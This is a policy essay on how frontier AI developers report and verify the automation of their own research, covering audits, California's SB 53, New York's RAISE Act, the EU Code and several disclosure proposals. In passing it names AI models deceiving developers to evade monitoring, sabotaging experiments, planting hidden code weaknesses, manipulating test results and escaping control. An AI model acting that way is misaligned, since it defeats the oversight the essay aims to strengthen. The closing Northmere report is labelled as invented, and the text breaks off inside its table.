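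METR is more independent than an accounting firm in one respect. It is funded by donations and takes no fee for its assessments, although AI companies give it access and free tokens (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Companies pay the accounting firms that audit them. But a listed company must have an audit every year and tell investors if it changes auditors. Anthropic has no comparable duty to invite METR back, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

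METR also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Professional rules for American accountants generally require auditors who are negotiating a job with a client to leave that client's audit until the matter is settled. This rule is easier to follow for a firm with thousands of auditors than for a small nonprofit in a field where the companies it assesses compete for the same experts.

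Auditors can also be sued. Under Section 11, an accounting firm that consents to the use of its audit opinion in a registration statement is liable for material errors in the statements it audited, unless it shows that it investigated reasonably. METR published its assessment on its own website, where that rule doesn't apply. To cite such an assessment in a prospectus as an expert's opinion, a developer would normally need the evaluator's written consent, and the evaluator would then be liable in the same way. Few nonprofits could afford that liability for an estimate that might reasonably be 1.3 or 3.

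A financial auditor who can't get essential records must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. The SEC generally won't accept the company's financial statements in either case, so the company has a strong reason to grant access. An AI developer that refuses an evaluator's request may face only a critical sentence in the published report.

Auditors and METR also differ in what they can publish. An auditor's public opinion is mostly standard wording, whereas METR could explain its reasoning at length and describe its disagreements. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this openness is how outsiders can tell good evaluators from lenient ones. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are currently too imprecise to verify, and that evaluators should instead investigate like scientists and publish as much evidence as they can.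 Auditors can keep their evidence private because other institutions check their work. No institution checks METR's work, so the redactions removed much of the protection that published evidence would have provided.

Cotra's objection to "verification" is weaker for some claims about research automation, such as the share of merged code written by Claude. That share can be counted using a published definition, and an accounting firm could examine it under existing standards for attesting to information outside the financial statements. Suppose the firm checks 200 randomly chosen lines and finds that Claude wrote 160. The true share is then probably between 74 and 86 percent, which is enough to refute a claim of 95 percent. The firm would need to check about 6,100 lines to estimate the share to within one percentage point. Such an examination has to be commissioned separately because an ordinary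 audit includes no opinion on operating metrics.

### The White House accord's auditors

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 will bring in more outside assessors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems and a planned ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

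In early December, officials met the six companies and set a deadline for hiring an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, writes that the companies have until December 31 and that the auditors will "monitor model safety". That phrase doesn't specify whether they will examine research automation. An auditor could reasonably include a company's automation threshold, because meeting it triggers safety measures. The share of code written by AI and the number of agent-workdays would be harder to include, because they are mostly claims about productivity.

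The order of the deadlines may also cause problems. Stan reports that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews, so they are supposed to hire auditors before settling the standards those auditors might use. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to work with "auditors or evaluators." If an arrangement like METR's is enough to meet the pledge, one company's auditor could spend months on acceleration while another's never looks at it.

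### Grades of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, from a time-limited examination of particular systems to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Most public claims about research automation have had no audit at all, so a scale for them has to start below the first of these levels. The scale below ranks claims by how much an outsider can check, not by how likely they are to be true.

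| Grade | What supports the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare statement | The company's word | OpenAI's "early signs" of recursive self-improvement |
| 2. Statement with a method | A definition and an account of how the company got the number | Anthropic's figure of more than 80 percent of merged code |
| 3. Outside review of the company's argument | An expert's opinion on evidence that the company selected | METR's review of the February 2026 risk report |
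| 4. Outside assessment of internal data | An expert's own analysis, with some evidence withheld | METR's estimate that progress had doubled |
| 5. Examination against a standard | An accountable auditor applying published rules | None of the claims discussed here |
| 6. Reproducible public result | Published data and methods that anyone can rerun | Epoch AI's tests for faster progress |

Anthropic's eightfold figure for code per engineer falls between the first two grades, because the company explains what it counted but gives two baselines. OpenAI's announcement that it had achieved an AI research intern is similar, because the company defined the term but gave no pass mark.

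The fourfold figure from Anthropic's March poll is in grade 2. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that a third party survey employees, managers and leaders instead, and that Anthropic define more precisely what it means by a speedup. A third-party survey would raise the grade because Anthropic would no longer control the questions and the follow-up, but employees would be no better at imagining their work without AI.

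A careful calculation doesn't make the number it starts from more reliable. Kwa (2026) took Anthropic's eightfold figure, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as older code, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Anyone can check the mathematics, but the conclusion depends on a count that only Anthropic can verify and an assumption about quality that may be wrong. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

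Epoch AI fits several trends to measures of AI capability, including a straight line, an exponential curve and a line with a single bend. It accepts the bend only if the improvement in fit justifies the added complexity. Other researchers can repeat the analysis, change the assumptions and see whether the result holds. But such public data can only show that models are improving faster. To find out whether AI is the reason, an assessor needs the staffing records, experiment logs and unreleased results that companies are least willing to publish.

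## What AI laws already require companies to report

Governments can require companies to give them information that isn't made public. California already requires the largest AI developers to report on risks from models they use internally, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union has a code with similar commitments. None of the three requires a company to report how much of its research AI does. California does ban some misleading statements, even if no investor relied on them.

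### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The law covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

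Most of these duties depend on how SB 53 defines catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Automating AI research is not on this list, so it matters under SB 53 only if it makes one of these incidents more likely, for example by giving the agents that run a company's experiments enough access to escape its control.

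SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The company chooses the thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites automated AI research as one capability for which companies have set them. If a company includes a threshold for automated AI research in its SB 53 framework, ignoring it is a violation. Anthropic keeps its threshold in its voluntary scaling policy instead.

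Companies must also publish a report when they deploy a new model, but SB 53 defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party. A model that a company uses only for its own research therefore requires no public report. If the company has assessed whether using its models internally could lead to a catastrophe, it sends a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

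The public can't see these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal models, but amendments removed that requirement, according to a California Legislature analysis. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report, but only about critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The report would not have to cover a doubling in a company's research speed, because that alone is not a critical safety incident.

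### Misleading statements and the people who can report them

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable statement can still break the law.

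These bans cover some statements that securities law doesn't. The state does not have to show that anyone bought or sold shares, relied on the statement or lost money, and the statement can appear anywhere, including in a blog post. But only the state attorney general can sue, and the legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

The bans do little about exaggerated claims of automation. If a company claimed that AI wrote 80 percent of its code when the true figure was 40 percent, the false claim would not be about catastrophic risk. The same is true of most claims about output per engineer, staff productivity and models that helped build themselves. A claim about an automation threshold is the most likely to be covered, because companies set these thresholds to manage risk.

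Enforcement of SB 53 depends heavily on insiders. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves the state to rely on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does require a company that redacts a published document to explain the redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the attorney general investigates.

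Outside evaluators can help, but SB 53 doesn't directly require companies to use them, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out. The paper also mentions a METR report that was the first to assess the risks of internal use at several companies together. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR examine their strongest internal models.

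SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also give them a way to report concerns anonymously within the company and monthly updates on any investigation. The legislature removed contractors from these protections before it passed the bill.

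Other employees have some protection too. Kodama and Chen's guide for staff at AI companies, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), explains that a general California law covers any employee in the state who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken a statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as SB 53's main success, because employees can now report misleading statements about a safety framework. But an engineer who knows only that the company has overstated how much of its code AI writes would struggle to identify a violation of SB 53. Federal securities law, which has its own whistleblower protections, would be more useful in that case.

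### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the bill was not specific enough. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

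The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53's wording. The definition of catastrophic risk, the bans on misleading statements and the good-faith exception are nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws require identical frameworks. Kodama and Chen think New York's framework must be more detailed, and the text supports them. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

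A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries of risk from internal use. A company that wants to report less often than every three months needs the office's agreement, which California doesn't require. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees will have to rely on other laws.

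The act also lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The office might be able to use this power to require figures on research automation without a new statute, though a company could argue that such figures have too little to do with catastrophic risk. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

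### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show by other means that it complies.

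Unlike the American laws, the Code mentions research automation. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that signatories must consider "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a source of systemic risk. Signatories always have to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Automation could contribute to any of these, but the Code doesn't treat it as a risk in its own right.

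What a model can do is also different from how much work a company has automated with it. Tests of two equally capable models would give the same result even if one company let its model run most of its experiments and the other used its model only to fix code.

Signatories to the Code must send the European AI Office a report about each model, which comes closer to disclosing a level of automation. They must describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation" of other models. A company could comply by writing that its researchers use the model to write code and analyze experiments, without saying whether the model does 5 percent of this work or 95 percent.

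It is also unclear how far the EU rules apply to models that a company never releases. The Code defines "use" to include the developer's own use, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers internal use. Signatories prepare their reports when they bring a model to the EU market, so they might not prepare one for a model they keep for their own research.

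Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than either state can impose. Kodama and Chen, writing in January, expected enforcement to begin in August 2026. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities.

### No federal statute yet

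Congress has not passed a law that requires developers to report on research automation or overrides SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But neither that order nor the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies can repeal a state statute.

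In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

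Senate negotiators worked on another draft in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November midterms could lead to a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

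Overriding the state laws could remove their bans on misleading statements and their requirement that companies summarize internal risk. Federal audits might produce better information than those summaries, but they would show how far a company has automated its research only if auditors were required to examine that automation.

### What goes into an internal-use report

Delaney and colleagues compare the three sets of rules and conclude that companies have a lot of discretion over what to include, especially under the two state laws.

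| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| How often | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the office accepts | When the company brings a model to market, with later updates |
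| Required content | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same as SB 53 | How the company uses the model, why it considers the risks acceptable, and its security measures |
| Mentions research automation | No | No | Yes, as a source of risk |
| Requires a figure for automation | No | No | No |

The guide recommends one format that would satisfy all three. It suggests that companies report how much computing power they use for experiments designed by AI and for those designed by people, how their spending on AI for research compares with researchers' salaries, and how much AI-written code they merge without human review. It also suggests surveying staff, with attention to how the questions are worded and who is asked. Delaney and colleagues say that some of their recommendations go beyond the legal minimum. A company could leave out all of these figures and still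 comply with the state laws.

### Testing a "not yet"

Suppose a large developer says publicly that its research is "not yet" twice as fast, but estimates internally that it is about twice as fast. This is close to what happened with Anthropic's August risk report.

Under SB 53, the attorney general would first have to connect the statement to catastrophic risk. The statement would probably not be covered if it appeared in a post about productivity, because it doesn't mention weapons, crimes or loss of control. The connection would be much easier to make if it appeared in a risk report, where the company may be using it to argue that its models are safe.

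The statement would also have to be materially misleading. If the risk is low whether the factor is 1.9 or 2.1, the missing detail may not be material, and METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. The good-faith exception would also help a company whose best estimate really was below two, but would be much less help if the estimate was 2.3 and executives chose "not yet" to avoid attention.

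The attorney general would have a stronger case if the company's SB 53 framework required extra security measures once research had doubled in speed. Saying "not yet" would then imply that the company didn't have to take those measures. If the company knew that it had to, it would have misled the public about its compliance, and failing to take them would be a separate violation. A company that keeps the threshold in a voluntary policy avoids much of this risk, so SB 53 gives companies a reason to leave their most demanding commitments out of the framework that the state can enforce.

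The RAISE Act would lead to nearly the same result, but only for statements made on or after January 1, 2027. Under the EU rules, the result would depend mainly on what the company told the AI Office. If it gave the office the estimate of about two and an accurate account of the risks, its less informative public statement would probably not break the Code. The Commission could fine the company if it gave misleading information in response to a formal request.

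Anthropic's August statement probably violated none of these rules, based on the public facts. The clearest violation would be for a company to say it hasn't passed a threshold in its SB 53 framework when it knows it has.

### Reporting a risk without reporting a level

A company can report its risks accurately without revealing how quickly it is automating its research. Suppose AI agents design 10 percent of a company's experiments in the first quarter and 80 percent in the fourth, while the company improves its monitoring enough to keep the risk low. It could send California four summaries that all correctly conclude the risk is low. Another company might stay at 10 percent all year but have to report a higher risk because it gives its agents careless access to its systems.

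An inspector could check a company's reported level of automation, such as the share of experiments designed by AI, against its logs. Outsiders can't easily test a risk assessment because it depends on many judgments, though the risk may seem more important to a regulator that wants to prevent deaths. The level of automation can also give an earlier warning. Delaney and colleagues argue that detailed reporting on research automation would give governments and the public "a leading indicator of accelerating AI capabilities."

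Even their guide would not always produce that indicator. They recommend detailed reports on internal systems that pose a higher risk than anything the company has released. If the company sells the same model with the same safeguards, the internal version no longer qualifies for a detailed report, even though it may still be doing most of the company's research.

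## Proposals for reporting levels of automation

Outsiders can infer little about how much research a model does from whether a company sells it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* therefore counts a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that train other models, even if customers can use the same model. Other proposals also focus on the work models do, but they differ on who should see the information and whether the law should require disclosure.

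### Quarterly filings to the federal government

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has the most developed plan for a legal duty to report. The plan, published in August 2026 in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. SB 53's heaviest duties depend on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory with no products could avoid them but still have to report under ARI's plan.

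The plan borrows from two SEC forms: the 10-Q, a quarterly report, and the 8-K, a notice that listed companies file within four business days of certain events. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their research, and again within four business days of discovering a material shift. The main measure would be the share of computing power spent on autonomous work in each of four categories. Developers could supplement this measure with their own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work AI agents had done.

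Each filing would also have to say whether people can and do step in before AI output goes into wider research, whether they have enough time and information to judge it, and whether the developer's procedures give them real control. The developer would also report the share of outputs that a person examined. Both the description and the share are needed, because a developer could truthfully report that a person approved every change even if a reviewer approved 2,000 changes in an eight-hour day, spending about 14 seconds on each.

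The filings would be confidential. Developers would publish summaries only for the category that covers safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish an annual report that combined the companies' data. A developer could face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but not for correcting an honest mistake or for "a truthful disclosure alone." This would remove one reason to understate automation. Developers would still have an incentive to stay just below a threshold, because ARI would also require them to set thresholds for automated research and respond when they cross one.

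ARI leaves the measurement details to regulators, who would have to decide what counts as a material shift. If agents' share of computing power rose by two percentage points a week, no single week's increase would look material, but the share would rise by 26 points in a quarter. A workable rule would measure the change since the last filing.

### Publishing without a mandate

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants companies to publish more information than ARI proposes, but doesn't want the law to require it. Its recommendations respond to a July 2026 letter in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP asks companies for information about general AI capabilities, capabilities useful for AI research, their own use of automation, their risk management and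 incidents, and the documents that specify how their models should behave. On automation, it suggests reporting how often people review or intervene in each type of task, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people.

IFP wants Congress to require disclosure about risk management, incidents and model behavior, and to protect whistleblowers, but it would leave reporting of the automation metrics voluntary. Voluntary reporting fits IFP's general preference for policies that impose little burden if the risks turn out to be small. It is less consistent with IFP's view that the public interest in companies' automation outweighs their commercial concerns. IFP observes that companies disclose most of this information in a limited way or not at all. It hopes that employees and industry groups will press for more, but a company could still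 withhold an embarrassing figure.

Two federal bills that IFP describes also would not require developers to report a level of automation. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, much as California does, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer because it would require developers to report internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can greatly speed up AI research or take it over. But agents mostly do research because researchers ask them to, so "unprompted" could exclude nearly all the automation companies now describe.

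### Reporting to investors

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using securities law to require companies to disclose information about AI. Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K and to describe each year how they manage cyber risk. The paper proposes adding an 8-K item for AI incidents and a section in the annual report on how the company uses AI, who oversees it and which outside suppliers the company depends on.

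One study used an AI model to classify the tone of 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. About two-thirds were positive, and few concerned safety. This is weak evidence that companies hide bad news, since the form requires them to announce major contracts and financial results, which are often good news. But the filings do show that existing rules produce little information about AI risks.

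Their proposed trigger for reporting is an effect on the business. A model failure that mispriced loans would count, as would a long outage. A developer whose research doubled in speed without any failure would probably have nothing to report under the incident item, although it might have to discuss the change in its annual report. Anthropic's November determination is a borderline case, because it committed the company to expensive security work.

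The cybersecurity rule's deadline also starts at a different point from ARI's. Its four business days begin when the company decides that an incident is material, a decision it may not delay unreasonably, while ARI's deadline runs from the discovery of the shift. If an acceleration emerges gradually from test scores, the two starting points could be months apart.

When Strauss and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI were both private and not subject to these reporting rules. Strauss and colleagues proposed requiring such companies to register with the SEC, for example once they had raised $1 billion privately or had 250 shareholders. Anthropic has since become subject to the rules by listing on the stock market, but a rival that stays private would still not be.

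| Proposal | Who reports | What | When | To whom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Developers above the computing and spending limits | Share of computing power used for autonomous work, and human review | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material shift | Federal government, with some public summaries | Penalties for knowing falsehoods or missing records, possible examination |
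| IFP | Frontier developers and industry groups | Five kinds of information, including automation metrics | No fixed schedule | Mostly the public | None for withholding metrics |
| *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* | Developers that use models for privileged tasks | Capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | Public summary, with details for regulators and evaluators | None of its own, but companies could use it for reports that laws require |
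| Strauss and colleagues | Companies that report to the SEC | AI incidents, and how the company uses and manages AI | Within four business days of a material incident, and annually | Investors and the public | SEC enforcement and private suits |

Under the framework for internal deployments, companies would report how long agents work without human direction and what share of internal AI use goes to internally deployed models. But of the four disclosures that it says companies should make first, only the share of training pipeline changes that a human expert reviews would reveal much about the extent of automation. The other three concern worrying behavior, differences from public models and safety measures. A regulator who received only these four disclosures would learn more about a company's precautions than about how it does its research.

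### Which numbers are worth having

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and discusses how hard each would be to collect and how sensitive it is. It recommends four in particular for confidential reporting to governments: the division of computing power between activities, the share of research spending that goes to computing, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert research.

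Computing's share of spending, which they call the capital share, is the easiest to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for research and development / total research and development spending × 100

A developer's capital share should rise as AI takes over work from people, but other things raise it too. If a developer spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 75 percent. If it then spends another $2 billion on a large training run, the share rises to 83 percent, even though people still do the same work.

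How a developer divides its computing power helps to separate these cases. Developers use chips to train models, run experiments, serve customers and run models for their own staff. If the share for staff grows from 5 to 20 percent while the share for customers stays the same, agents are probably doing more of the company's work. Companies already track their chips closely, so most of the data should exist, but they would need common categories before anyone could compare their figures.

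Neither of these metrics shows who makes the important choices. To find out, Chan and colleagues suggest a short staff survey each time a company launches a training run, divides computing power between teams or decides to release a model. Staff would say whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. The survey would cover research judgment, which counts of code leave out. But it relies on honest answers, and researchers may not like to admit how much of a decision came from AI.

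Attempts at subversion include sabotaging an experiment, putting a hidden weakness into code or manipulating test results. A rising count could mean that models are behaving worse or that the company has become better at detecting such attempts. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that companies record how they detected each attempt, how serious it was and whether it looked deliberate.

Other metrics would be more useful inside the company. Software could track whether researchers spend less time writing code and more time directing agents. The company could also randomly sample AI-written code and analyses, note how thoroughly people had reviewed each one, and count the defects that emerged later. That would test whether the review works, which can't be determined from the share of outputs reviewed.

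Most of these figures describe automation that has already happened, and research speed is far from proportional to the share of work automated. Under Amdahl's law, if agents did 90 percent of the work in no time, research could go at most 10 times as fast. At 95 percent the limit is 20 times, and at 99 percent it is 100 times. A shortage of computing power would probably limit the speedup well before it reached 100 times. Still, a regulator who treated a rise from 95 to 99 percent as small could miss the most important change.

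### Three companies, three sets of lines

AI companies already have levels of a sort in the automation thresholds of their safety policies, but the thresholds don't measure the same thing.

Anthropic's current policy has a single threshold, which would be met by either a company-wide doubling of progress or the ability to replace its whole research staff. From March 2025, the policy had separate levels for fully automating entry-level AI research and for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the entry-level threshold took more subjective judgment than it would like. The current policy omits that level, though Anthropic writes in it that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" might be sensible.

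The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described this version as the foundation of its approach. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces each generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. High calls for stronger security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not yet specified its safeguards for Critical. Until it does, the framework calls for a halt to further development.

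*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains what would make a research scientist "superhuman", even though models already outperform people at many narrow tasks. It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in GPT-5.5's safety document with no outside evaluators.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, keeps "critical" levels for machine learning research. Under the September 2025 wording, a model reaches one level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another if it can fully automate the work of any Google research team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The April update added lower "tracked" levels in some areas, but the one grouped with research automation concerns stealth and situational awareness, not how much research AI does.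 Google DeepMind may judge whether a level has been reached from its own experience of accelerating research as well as from tests. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement that still relies on internal judgment.

| | Faster progress | Replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Double the pace without significant AI help, observed or expected | Whole research staff, at up to five times the cost |
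| OpenAI, High | No test of pace | A strong mid-career engineer's help for every researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | One-fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | A superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than in the past | Any team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

A hypothetical developer shows how much the thresholds differ. Its agents help every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. A model upgrade that took 20 weeks in 2024, before AI contributed much, now takes 13, and the company expects the next one to take nine, mainly because of AI. The developer has crossed OpenAI's High threshold. It has also crossed Anthropic's, because it expects to upgrade its models more than twice as fast as in 2024, and faster still if the trend continues. It is well below OpenAI's Critical threshold, which would require an upgrade in four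 weeks. Whether it has crossed Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a speedup of about 1.5 times counts as "substantial".

Cost can reverse the order. A system that could do the work of the entire research staff for four times their pay would meet Anthropic's test, but Google DeepMind could reasonably say that the cost was not comparable. Readers therefore learn little from a company's announcement that it has "reached its automation threshold" unless they know which threshold it means, and a regulator couldn't rank the companies from these announcements alone.

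### Levels in self-driving cars

Engineers faced a similar problem with cars. SAE International, a standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road. At Level 3, the system drives under certain conditions, and the driver has to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system never needs the driver to take over but works only within set limits, such as one part of a city, while a Level 5 system has no such limits.

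These levels describe who does which part of the driving and who must deal with a failure. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do. The levels don't measure how well the system drives, so a poor Level 4 car could crash more often than a good Level 2 car.

AI research could have levels of the same kind. For each phase of the work, a company would report how much people do themselves, how much AI does with a person approving every output, how much AI does with people checking a sample, and how much AI does with no routine checks. A company might find that AI writes 70 percent of its code with people checking only a sample, while people still make 95 percent of the decisions about what to study. A single level for the whole company would hide that difference. Chan and colleagues propose permission lists that record what AI systems may do without approval.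 These lists would show the intended level, and logs would show whether practice matched it.

California's experience with test reports is less encouraging. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies that test self-driving cars to report every year how many miles they drove and how often the system disengaged because it failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Journalists used the figures to rank companies, but a company can improve its ratio of miles to disengagements by choosing easier roads or counting fewer events. Apple had been reporting roughly one disengagement per mile. During 2018 it switched to counting only "important" disengagements and reported about one for every 2,000 miles. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, argued that the figures were a poor way to judge whether a car was ready for the road.

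OpenAI's figure for how often people intervened in successful agent tasks could mislead in the same way. It would fall if the agents improved, but also if staff gave them easier tasks or stopped paying attention. If companies competed to publish the lowest rate, they would have a reason to discourage the interventions that catch mistakes. Companies that publish an intervention rate also need to describe the tasks and report how many defects were found by checking the results afterward. The California reports still had some value because they showed which companies were testing on public roads and how much.

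### Grades of ore

Mining companies also sell shares based on deposits that investors can't see. SEC rules that became mandatory in 2021 require them to report mineral resources separately from mineral reserves. Resources are classed as inferred, indicated or measured, depending on how good the geological evidence is. Reserves are the part that a company could mine profitably, as shown by at least a preliminary feasibility study, and are classed as probable or proven. A company must get better evidence for an inferred resource, however large, before converting it into a reserve.

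A "qualified person" has to prepare the supporting technical report. This person must have at least five years of relevant experience and belong to a recognized professional body that can discipline its members. The person may be an employee of the company, but the company has to disclose this. Canada introduced similar rules in 2001, after the collapse of Bre-X, a company that had claimed an enormous gold deposit in Indonesia. Independent tests in 1997 showed that someone had added gold to the samples.

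The mining rules grade the strength of the evidence separately from the size of the claim. For AI research, a complete count from tested logs could be "measured", an estimate from a random sample "indicated", and a staff survey "inferred". Any headline using the fourfold output figure from Anthropic's March poll would then label it "inferred", and would give the share of code written by AI a higher grade. The rules also distinguish resources, which are minerals in the ground, from reserves, which are the part that can be mined profitably. Code written by agents is comparable to a resource, because its value to investors depends on whether it leads to better models sooner.

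The comparison with mining has limits. Ore stays in the ground, so a second geologist can check an estimate by drilling another hole, but nobody can rerun a quarter of research without AI to measure how much AI sped it up. No professional body can expel someone for measuring acceleration badly. Mining also took decades and several scandals to develop its standards.

### A completed report

The example report below combines parts of these designs. Northmere AI and all its figures are invented. The report covers January 1 to March 31, 2027. The baseline is the same quarter of 2026 unless a definition specifies a different one. The company's chief scientist signed the report.

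| Metric and definition | Result | Baseline | Uncertainty | Checker | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-designed experiments: share of experimental chip-hours spent on designs that AI wrote and no person edited | 34% | 9% | ±3 points, from a sample of 1,000 chip-hours | Accounting firm | Public |
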